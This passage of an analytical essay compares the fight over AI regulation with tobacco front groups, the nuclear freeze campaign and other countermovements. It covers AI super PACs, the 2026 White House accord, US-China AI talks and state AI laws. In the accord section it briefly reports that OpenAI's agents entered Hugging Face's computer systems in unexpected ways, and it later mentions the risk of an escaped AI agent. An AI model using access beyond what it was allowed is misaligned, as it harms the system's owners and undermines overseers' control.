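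The most important partner was Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group that the industrialist David Koch co-founded in 1984. Tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave it at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002. In the early 1990s, Philip Morris gave $400,000 for a campaign aimed at undecided Democrats on a House committee whose votes mattered to President Clinton's health plan, which included a cigarette tax. When someone at Philip Morris asked in 1999 whether the group was worth its funding, a vice president replied that it had generated several thousand calls to Congress.

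In 2004 Citizens for a Sound Economy split into Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, which trained and supplied many of the first Tea Party groups five years later. Hyde and two others from RJ Reynolds's smokers' rights programme later led a public relations firm that advised both organisations.

These links show that the organisations and some of their staff had earlier ties to the tobacco industry, but not that the Tea Party would have been smaller without those ties. The $5.3 million comes to about $440,000 a year, and the Koch family and other industries also gave money. Fallin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one industry and that the archive contains only documents produced in litigation. They also list other causes, including the bank bailouts and the fight over President Obama's health reform. They give some weight to the companies' use of Boston Tea Party language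 in the 1980s and 1990s, but American opponents of taxes could easily have adopted that language on their own.

The tobacco companies helped sustain a lasting anti-government network, but they did not persuade its members to oppose smoke-free laws. In a 2011 survey of states without such laws, 72% of Tea Party supporters favoured them, compared with 75% of the movement's opponents. The Tea Party's national organisations were fighting these laws at the time.

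This may be a more useful precedent for accelerationism than the smokers' groups. A coalition that cannot recruit AI users can still ally with people who already dislike regulation. But their dislike may not extend to AI regulation, since most Republicans want more of it.

### Why delay ended in defeat

Smith and Malone think the smokers' groups probably helped to delay or weaken clean air laws and to pass laws protecting smokers' rights. *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a study of the National Smokers Alliance, finds that the alliance's attempts to weaken tobacco rules and taxes worked "only for some campaigns". The alliance operated nationally from 1994 to 1999, and in 2001 Humber announced that it would dissolve.

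The groups were weakest in local politics, even though the companies had created them mainly for that purpose. Town councillors heard from neighbours who disliked breathing smoke, and hired organisers had trouble recruiting enough people to outnumber them in town after town. The companies often responded by asking state legislatures for mild smoking laws that barred towns from passing stricter ones, which slowed the campaign for smoke-free places but did not stop it.

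In 1994 the press obtained thousands of pages that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had copied at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. States began suing that year to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In the 1998 settlement the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising, close the Tobacco Institute and make their internal documents public. By 2000 Philip Morris's own research ranked it among the least trusted companies in the United States, according to *‘Public enemy no. 1’*, a study of the industry's gifts to AIDS charities.

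The federal government sued separately, accusing the companies of racketeering. Citizens for a Sound Economy lobbied against the case, and in July 1999 Congress refused to fund it. Three government departments provided the money, and the Justice Department filed the suit in September. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies and their affiliated organisations had conspired to defraud the public. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022) note in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* that her ruling ran to 1,682 pages and identified 145 acts of racketeering. The companies appealed for 11 years before they began publishing the corrections she had ordered.

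Smoking was declining throughout this period. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, roughly a quarter in the mid-1990s, and fewer than one in eight by 2022. The decline began long before the smokers' groups existed, so neither their failure nor their exposure can explain most of it. But the decline left the companies with fewer smokers to recruit and made each new restriction easier to pass. AI companies are in the opposite position because they are gaining customers.

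Cigarette companies benefited greatly from delay. The FDA announced its plan to regulate tobacco in 1994, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority, and Congress granted it only in 2009, by which time Philip Morris supported the change. For much of that period, smoking killed more than 440,000 Americans a year. Tobacco control eventually succeeded, but if safety advocates are right that companies could build superintelligence within a few years, a 15-year delay in regulating AI would be a complete victory for the accelerationists.

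### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group has raised at least $50 million from the AI company Perplexity, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Of its two affiliated super PACs, Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans.

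Leading the Future's policy offshoot, Build American AI, is a non-profit that is allowed to lobby without naming its donors. It had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. The public doesn't know whether AI companies or executives have also given to it directly.

Build American AI says it wants to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep innovation and jobs in the United States. It asks for a single national standard to replace separate state rules. Companies could reasonably want this, since complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small firms. But Transformer found that neither the group nor its affiliates had ever explained in detail what the standard should contain, and they had supported efforts to overturn state laws before any federal replacement existed. In one advertisement, the group says Congress "must act now", which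 could appeal to someone who wants stricter rules. But in the letter it drafts for supporters to send, it asks legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations.

Build American AI describes its supporters as "grassroots". By early March 2026, it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on Google and Meta ads that asked people for their contact details and were seen 10 million to 12 million times. Transformer concludes that these ads were apparently the main way the group gathered its list of more than 500,000 names. Leading the Future's leaders have since put the number close to a million.

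Build American AI therefore paid about a dollar per name, whereas Gottlieb's Wise Use supporters sent him an average of more than $40 each. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gottlieb was asking for money and Build American AI was not, and many people on its list may sincerely agree with it. But typing an email address into a form is no evidence that someone would attend a hearing. Brad Carson, co-leader of the pro-regulation non-profit Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". He is a political opponent, but Build American AI has not published figures for letters, calls or meetings that would prove him wrong.

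A list of supporters can be useful even if few of them do anything. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. The group graded politicians on their policies, set up local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Few supporters became effective organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss crypto policy as the concern of a few executives, and journalists who doubted that many "crypto voters" existed had to report the group's figures as well. Chris Lehane, who often gets credit for the crypto industry's political strategy, is now OpenAI's head of global affairs.

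### Are the AI groups front groups?

Leading the Future names its donors, so it is neither a front group nor astroturf. The position of non-profits is less clear.

| Group | Known backers | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| National Smokers Alliance | Philip Morris, for almost all its money | Kept funders off its materials |
| Get Government Off Our Back | RJ Reynolds | Never named the company |
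| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Perplexity, the Brockmans | Reports its donors |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future | Need not name donors |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | Has one disclosed donor |

Build American AI's advertisements openly ask people to help the AI industry, and the leaders of Leading the Future boast to reporters about the list of names it has collected. Get Government Off Our Back, by contrast, would have lost most of its value if legislators had known that a cigarette company was running it. Build American AI would fully qualify as a front group if undisclosed companies were found to be directing it. Its use of the word "grassroots" is closer to astroturfing, because it presents names gathered through paid advertising as a popular movement.

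The lack of evidence for anything worse is only mildly reassuring, because no court has made AI companies' political files public. Courts did force the cigarette companies to hand over their files, but often years after the front groups had closed. As Apollonio and Bero point out, few other industries have had to release such records, so tobacco may look worse than they do partly because its record is more complete. They suggest asking how a new group pays for its events, who its earliest members were, and why established organisations have suddenly adopted its cause. Anyone can ask these questions about an AI group now, without waiting for a lawsuit to release its files.

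### Do safety groups depend on a few donors too?

Accelerationists reply that a few rich people created the safety movement, and there is a good deal of truth in this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have paid for much of the research and advocacy on AI risk for years. Both were also early investors in Anthropic. Public First Action calls its work a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion when Transformer reported on this. In the midterms, groups favouring regulation outspent their opponents.

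Reliance on donors doesn't make a group a front, however. Apollonio and Bero cite a survey in which nearly 90% of advocacy groups said they depended mainly on outside patrons. If outside funding were enough to make a group suspect, almost all of them would be, and so would some tobacco research. The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking organisation created by the 1998 tobacco settlement, paid for part of Apollonio and Bero's study. They disclosed this, and readers can take it into account while still believing the memos the study quotes.

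A donor's financial interest matters more. Philip Morris sold cigarettes and paid the National Smokers Alliance to protect those sales. A philanthropist who funds research on extinction risk usually has no product that the research helps to sell. Moskovitz and Tallinn are harder cases because they have invested in Anthropic. An Anthropic investor would probably lose money if governments halted frontier development, but might profit from safety rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals. Self-interest is therefore a more plausible motive for funding groups that seek moderate regulation than for funding groups that want a pause.

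The safety movement would shrink a lot without its large donors. Many of its think tanks would close, and it could no longer pay for campaigns as large as those it funded in the midterms. The few hundred people who march in London would probably still march, since nobody has shown that they are paid.

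## How was the nuclear freeze movement answered, and is the AI race argument the same answer?

The Reagan administration answered the nuclear freeze movement by attacking its proposal and then offering voters other ways out of the arms race. The argument that the United States must beat China in AI closely resembles the attack, but it has no real equivalent of the offer, because the officials who make the argument have not explained how an AI race would end. The White House accord of September 2026 and the new talks with China only partly fill that gap.

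### A halt by both sides

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* mentions earlier freeze proposals from President Johnson in the 1960s and from Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican, in 1979. A Quaker organisation wanted the United States to stop unilaterally.

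Because Forsberg wanted both countries to stop, opponents could not fairly call her plan surrender. Supporters also argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit, since a single new missile would prove cheating. Voters could understand the plan without knowing anything about warheads.

In western Massachusetts, Randy Kehler and other activists collected 12,000 signatures to put a nuclear freeze measure on the ballot in three state senate districts. In November 1980 it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan.

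Reagan's budget plan and public remarks then helped the campaign recruit. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) describes a plan that would have raised military spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986 while cutting 83 social programmes. A severe recession followed. In October 1981 Reagan publicly discussed the possibility of a limited nuclear war in Europe.

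The freeze soon had support across the country. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, counts endorsements from 11 state legislatures, more than 200 city councils, hundreds of New England town meetings and over a hundred professional and civic organisations. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park for the largest political demonstration the country had seen. Nine states held referendums that autumn, and the freeze passed in all but Arizona. More than 11 million people voted for it that year.

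Polls regularly put support for the freeze at 70% or more, but much of it was shallow. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 43% of respondents had not heard of the campaign. An NBC News and Associated Press poll the next month found 74% in favour of a freeze by both sides, while 56% had not yet formed an opinion of Reagan's disarmament policies. Many people liked the idea when a pollster described it, and might also have liked another plan that promised to prevent a war.

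In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained seats in November, and in May 1983 the House passed one by 278 to 149. By then the text had grown from 16 lines to 152, and it left the president to decide "when and how" to freeze. Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that hawks and doves could both read whatever they wanted into it. A week after the vote, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn.

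Even a clear resolution would not have bound the president, and the referendums did not bind him either. Meyer notes in *How to Save the World* that state and local officials have no control over nuclear policy, and that judges and members of Congress usually have only indirect influence. The freeze campaign could therefore show its strength in hundreds of places, but only the White House could grant its main demand.

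### Opponents already in power

Opponents of arms control had organised before Forsberg wrote her proposal. In 1976 former officials, including the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, revived the Committee on the Present Danger to warn that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States. In 1978 the American Security Council, a pro-defence lobby, formed the Coalition for Peace Through Strength with members of Congress from both parties. Both groups fought the SALT II treaty of 1979, which would have limited long-range missiles.

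Judging by when each began, the freeze was as much a response to these groups as they were to it. Reagan belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger and gave dozens of its members jobs in his administration. The countermovements in the abortion and Wise Use cases had to look for allies in office, but the freeze movement's opponents already held the presidency, as accelerationists have since 2025.

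The case against the freeze rested on distrust of the Soviet Union. In March 1982 Reagan said that a freeze would make a Soviet "margin of superiority" permanent. The Soviets did have a clear lead in land-based missiles, but the United States was ahead at sea and in the air, so the freeze campaign's claim of rough parity was reasonable. Reagan also argued that the Soviets would have no reason to negotiate cuts if the Americans had already agreed to stop building. The actor Charlton Heston said in television advertisements in California that nobody could verify a freeze and that the Soviets would not honour one.

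The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, added two arguments. Its 1982 book *The Bishops and the Bomb*, by Philip Lawler, suggested that a nuclear war might stop after one or two strikes, which would make the existing arsenal less frightening. Gregory Fossedal, another Heritage writer, promoted a satellite-based missile defence that would make arms control "irrelevant". Lawler's argument was poor politics because talk of limited nuclear war was already driving people to join the freeze. Fossedal's was much more useful to the president.

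The White House ran its own campaign, which Maar and Peterson reconstruct from memos in the Reagan Library. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, urged colleagues to present Reagan as a peacemaker and to meet with freeze supporters instead of treating them as enemies. Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, doubted that officials could neutralise the movement. He advised them not to mock people whose beliefs might have moral roots and to work through the press and friendly think tanks. By late May the White House had an anti-freeze group under its communications director, David Gergen, and Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would not "succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted the word "freeze" itself.

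These are unusually direct records of officials planning to absorb a movement's appeal. But they show only what staff recommended, and the president did not always follow their advice. In November 1982 Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to organise some of the big demonstrations. His press office cited *Reader's Digest*, two other conservative magazines and State Department reports. An FBI report made public the following March found that the Kremlin did not "directly control or manipulate" the American movement. Soviet leaders did hope to benefit from the protests, especially in Western Europe, where they wanted governments to refuse new American missiles. Their interest was a reason to examine the freeze proposal carefully, but it did not make Forsberg or the Central Park demonstrators foreign agents.

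Religious voters worried the White House more. In November 1982, 276 Catholic bishops debated a letter that condemned the arms race. The next month, an anonymous memo circulated in the administration. It recommended using Reagan's opposition to abortion to regain the initiative, because Catholics who wanted a freeze often shared his view. Officials also hoped that evangelical Protestants would oppose the bishops. The television preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against "freezeniks", but evangelicals as a whole favoured a freeze by about three to one. The attempt to split the coalition had limited success, at least in 1982. Republicans lost seven percent of the Catholic vote in the midterms, although unemployment above 10% was probably a large part of the reason.

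### Offers in place of a freeze

The administration had more success with proposals that seemed to go further than the freeze. In November 1981, after large protests in Western Europe, Reagan proposed the Zero Option. NATO would cancel its plan to station new medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped all their equivalent missiles, the SS-20s. A freeze would have left the SS-20s in place, so Reagan could say that he wanted less danger than the protesters did.

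Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the Zero Option, expected the Soviets to refuse, and wanted them to take the blame. In July 1982 Nitze, by then Reagan's negotiator, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk near Geneva, but Washington rejected it. Reagan seems to have liked the Zero Option for simpler reasons than Perle did: he preferred cuts to limits, and "zero" was easy to explain.

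On 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield against incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. Fossedal had predicted that it would turn the movement "inside out". Reagan's allies clearly saw the political use of a missile shield, but this does not prove that Reagan had the same motive. He had disliked nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and the idea of a shield appealed to him for its own sake.

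Whatever the motive, SDI offered people who feared nuclear war protection that did not depend on trusting the Soviets. It could reassure voters as long as they believed it might work. The administration used similar reassurance in November 1983, when nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Officials did not dispute how horrific nuclear war would be, but they repeated across radio and television programmes that Reagan's policies were the best way to prevent it.

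### Why the campaign faded

The freeze campaign had little success in the 1984 presidential election. All the main Democratic candidates endorsed the freeze, but the nominee, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue, and Reagan beat him easily. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign then declined and in 1987 merged with SANE, an older peace group.

Maar gives two main reasons why the freeze campaign weakened. Politicians adopted the freeze without much commitment, sometimes voting for new missiles soon afterwards, and the Strategic Defense Initiative took away the campaign's momentum. He adds that the Soviet Union made trust harder when it shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and that public support for a freeze began to decline. Peterson also blames the campaign's loose structure, which left nobody with the authority to answer Reagan's accusations.

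Cortright, who took part in the disarmament movement, disputes part of this. He says approval of the freeze was 70% or more as the election approached, and argues that activists moved from marches to lobbying. Membership of SANE and similar groups peaked in 1986. That August the House voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests, although the Senate did not agree. Between 1985 and 1988 police arrested more than 13,000 people in protests at the Nevada test site.

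The two accounts fit together if Reagan made a freeze seem less urgent without changing what people thought of it. Meyer's general explanation is that people stop marching when governments appear able to manage the danger, even if the danger remains. By 1984 Reagan was saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A voter reassured by this could still favour a freeze but see no need to march for it.

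This fits poorly with the theory of mutual mobilisation, under which Reagan's re-election should have frightened freeze supporters into returning. They seem to have been less afraid of him by then. Their opponents also had less to do, because they had won the military build-up and there was no popular freeze resolution left to defeat. When Reagan later signed a treaty with the Soviets, some of his old allies were angry with him.

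### Who ended the arms race?

The treaty was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which the two governments agreed to destroy all their medium-range missiles on land. The main events leading to it were:

- **November 1981.** Reagan proposed the Zero Option.
- **March 1983.** He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", announced SDI, and offered to let each side keep 300 medium-range warheads for a time.
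- **November 1983.** The first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out.
- **January 1984.** Reagan gave a conciliatory speech that imagined a Soviet and an American couple meeting and comparing notes about their children.
- **January 1985.** The two governments agreed to resume talks.
- **March 1985.** Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader. In August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests.
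- **October 1986.** Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons in Reykjavik, but disagreed over SDI.
- **February 1987.** Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on medium-range missiles include limits on SDI.

Cortright credits protest with moving Reagan towards negotiation, and stresses that the change came before Gorbachev. The dates support the second point. Reagan's 1984 speech came 14 months before Gorbachev took office, and the agreement to resume talks came two months before. But Reagan may also have had other reasons to negotiate. In November 1983 a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officials, and reports of their fear may have shaken him. He also had an election to win, and by then he believed that the build-up had strengthened his bargaining position.

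The better evidence that protest influenced policy comes from Congress, where we can trace the pressure from activists to legislators to the White House instead of relying on a coincidence of dates. The original MX plan called for 200 missiles on a mobile system across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities, environmentalists and the Mormon church joined peace groups to stop it. Peace groups then lobbied against the missile itself, and Congress settled on 50. During this fight, Al Gore, then a congressman, and Senator William Cohen made their support for the MX conditional on serious arms negotiations. By late 1983 the administration had accepted a more flexible negotiating position.

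Supporters of the build-up can point out that the treaty carried out the Zero Option almost exactly. They argue that NATO had to install the missiles before the Soviets would make concessions to have them removed, because Soviet leaders had reason to wait as long as they hoped protesters would block the deployment. This argument is strong on the treaty's terms but explains its timing less well, since the Soviets refused to negotiate after the missiles arrived and agreed only under a new leader three years later. It also relies on a proposal that Perle had designed for the Soviets to reject, and that resembled the demand many European protesters had made on placards against both sides' missiles.

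Gorbachev's role is the easiest to see. His predecessors had faced the same build-up and protests without making a deal. He stopped testing first, and his concession in February 1987 cleared the way for the treaty. But he needed an American president who would sign, and some historians attribute Reagan's willingness to his private wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar objects that their account neglects domestic politics, and that Reagan left much of the detail of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control.

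Meyer argues that pressure from the movement restored arms control, which gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue his reforms. The first claim is plausible and fits the return to talks in January 1985. The second is harder to establish because Gorbachev had urgent economic reasons to cut military spending, whatever American activists did.

Most likely, protest helped make Reagan willing to negotiate, the deployments helped set the terms, and Gorbachev turned the talks into a treaty. Forsberg's proposal never became policy. Activists had trouble seeing even the treaty as a success. In 1987, Cortright found members of the German Green Party glum about it because they had failed to stop the missiles from arriving in the first place.

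### "We have to beat China"

Accelerationists often argue that if American companies slow down, China will take the lead in AI. Build American AI uses this argument against state regulation. President Trump made a related argument to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he called the United States the world leader in AI and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI.

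The AI race argument, like "peace through strength", is that restraint helps a rival. Both make domestic critics look naive, as if they had forgotten that the rival exists. The argument works best against proposals for one country to stop alone. Forsberg avoided this objection by asking both sides to stop. Some AI safety advocates do the same, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with its international "off switch", but a march outside OpenAI's office puts pressure on only one country's companies.

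Reagan said that a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead, whereas Trump says that America is ahead. If he is right, a mutual halt would lock in an American lead, and China would have more reason to object than America would. An accelerationist can reply that China would cheat, or would catch up by copying American models while American companies observed the halt. This is a serious objection, but it concerns enforcement and doesn't apply to a halt that both sides could verify.

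Reagan's argument also had a stated goal: the build-up would bring the Soviets to the negotiating table and lead to fewer weapons. Perle may not have meant it, but voters were told what the build-up was for, and Reagan did eventually achieve part of it. People who argue for beating China usually don't say how far ahead the United States needs to be, or what it would do once it got there. A safety advocate would add that winning is worthless if nobody can control the winning system. Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone can. Coming second could be a disaster if the leading country can control superintelligence, but if no one can, the race is dangerous even for the winner.

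The AI race is harder to stop than the nuclear arms race because of who pays for it. The government paid for missiles, and voters in a recession could see what they were giving up for them. Private investors pay for most AI development and expect a profit, so AI companies would have a reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

### Could anyone verify a halt?

Verification was the freeze campaign's weakest technical point, but parts of a freeze could be checked. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and seismographs could detect most underground tests. Production was harder to check because satellites couldn't see into factories. The INF Treaty dealt with this by letting each side inspect the other's bases and watch the gates of a missile plant.

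Satellites can also find a large data centre, since it needs land, power lines and cooling, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company could divide the training among several sites. Unlike a missile, a finished model can be copied onto a drive. Better methods may also let developers train a dangerous model with fewer chips, so any limit would need regular revision.

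Chips offer the best opportunity for verification. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could try to count them, demand access to the buildings that house them, and require equipment that records how they are used. Rival governments have not tried such a system on each other, and China and the United States would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable commercial and military sites. In the 1980s Soviet leaders resisted intrusive inspections for years before Gorbachev accepted them. The accelerationists' doubts about verification are therefore reasonable, but they are also a reason to start work on it early.

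### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, weeks after AI executives themselves called for a slower pace, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that asks each company to keep controls on its models, staff its own safety team, submit to outside audits or evaluations, and have a board committee check that problems get fixed. None of it is legally enforceable. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

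CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will also announce how they plan to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. OpenAI's agents did roughly this to Hugging Face in July. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board review.

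The accord is a concession to safety advocates who wanted outside testing, provided that the auditors are independent and their findings are made public. It gives nothing to those who wanted a pause, because it does not stop or slow the development of any model. The company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement the freeze campaign would never have accepted for the Pentagon.

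The accord could still become stronger. The law firm Arnold & Porter's client note *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might ask why a developer skipped an audit that its competitors had promised. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported at the signing that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

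An opponent co-opts a movement by adopting part of its demand or language in a way that weakens the movement. The order Trump signed on the day of the accord is a good candidate, because it told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Safety advocates use "superintelligence" for the future systems that some of them want to ban. If the word comes to include every chatbot and spam filter, a ban will sound absurd. Arnold & Porter note that the order also started work on a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

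Cicconi recommended something similar in 1982 when he told colleagues to adopt the word "freeze". He recorded his purpose in a memo, but no comparable document has appeared about Trump's order, and the president may simply like the sound of the phrase.

The accord has not visibly weakened the movement so far. The walkouts in dozens of American cities came three weeks after the signing, and groups that favour regulation did well in the November elections. But Reagan's offers also took time to work. The Central Park rally came seven months after the Zero Option, and the campaign declined after 1984.

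### The talks with China

Official American and Chinese talks on AI resumed in May 2026 after a break of about two years. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their other main agreement was to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

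Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. He says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two governments expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, while continuing to compete. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami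 in December.

None of these agreements limits what either country may build. They are closer to the hotline between Washington and Moscow than to a freeze. A hotline is still worth having, because an early warning about an escaped AI agent could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The talks are not clearly a concession to the safety movement, either. They resumed before the Hugging Face attack and the largest protests, and both governments have their own reasons to avoid accidents. By contrast, White House memos from 1982 tied arms control announcements directly to the freeze campaign. Historians may find similar documents about AI, but for now any link between the talks and the safety movement is a guess.

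The talks could still make a pause less likely. Meyer points out that governments have often used arms control to manage domestic opposition as well as the arms race. After a worldwide campaign against nuclear testing, the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and governments then tested more often underground. People were safer from fallout and most protesters stopped, but weapons development continued. A US–China agreement on how to test AI could also reduce protest while development continued, if it convinced the public that the two governments had AI under control.

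Exchanging safety tests with China could also weaken the race argument, because officials who do so will find it harder to say that China would never cooperate. Xi told Trump, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". He risks little by saying this, and he may be trying to win over foreign opinion, as Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was when he suspended new SS-20 deployments in European Russia in March 1982. American officials could test Xi's sincerity by proposing a specific limit with inspections, but so far neither government has publicly offered one.

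## Which features predict a lasting stalemate, and does the AI contest have them?

The historical contests lasted longest when opposing political parties took up the two sides and each side had supporters who would have stayed without corporate money. Americans have begun to divide over AI by party, but accelerationism still lacks supporters who would stay without that money. A policy stalemate requires only that each side can block the other, which has been roughly the situation in Congress since the midterm elections of November 2026.

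### The four endings compared

The contest over abortion has endured, with large swings in policy. Wise Use disappeared as a separate movement, but many of its activists continued in Republican politics and a wider opposition to regulation. The tobacco companies' groups lost slowly, and the freeze campaign faded after partial concessions.

In the table, "present" means a feature was strong enough to shape the contest, "partly" means it was weak, temporary or limited to one side, and "absent" means it hardly mattered.

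| Feature | Abortion | Wise Use | Tobacco | Nuclear freeze | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral identity | Present | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Partisan sorting | Present | Present | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Independent constituency: movement | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partly |
| Independent constituency: countermovement | Present | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
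| Balanced resources | Present | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Several open venues | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Present |
| Partial satisfaction by the state | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly |
| Evidence able to discredit one side | Absent | Partly | Present | Absent | Partly |

Partisan sorting and an independent constituency are more likely predictors of a lasting stalemate than money or access to many venues, because they kept abortion and Wise Use activists involved after defeats. Cigarette companies were far richer than their critics and could fight in towns, states, courts and Congress, but their smokers' groups still collapsed.

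The AI contest matches Wise Use in five of the table's eight rows, tobacco in three, and abortion and the freeze in two each. The Wise Use fight over public land ended close to a policy stalemate, so the AI contest may too. But the rows are not equally important, and recoding the evidence against AI companies as "present" would tie tobacco with Wise Use.

### Does government enable both sides without satisfying them?

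Meyer and Staggenborg expect conflicts between movements and countermovements to last where governments give challengers access to policymaking but not enough concessions to make them stop campaigning. A federal law that overrode state rules and left safety advocates no other place to press their case would have counted against this condition in the AI contest, as would a national compromise that moderates on both sides accepted. Neither had happened by early December 2026.

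Safety advocates have won the most in California. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, requires certain developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In September 2026 he signed two more laws. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law.

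Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, despite what some headlines suggested. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit could reduce a company's legal liability for harm, so companies have some reason to get one. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies. The software industry was divided over the bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

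New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed covered AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. It required them to publish security protocols, disclose serious incidents and make sure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it.

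Accelerationists have also won in the states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court, and the state replaced the act before any court ruled. The new law relies on notices to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says it drops important testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

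Accelerationists' main legislative aim is federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. They have tried several routes:

- July 2025: the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
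- March 2026: the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
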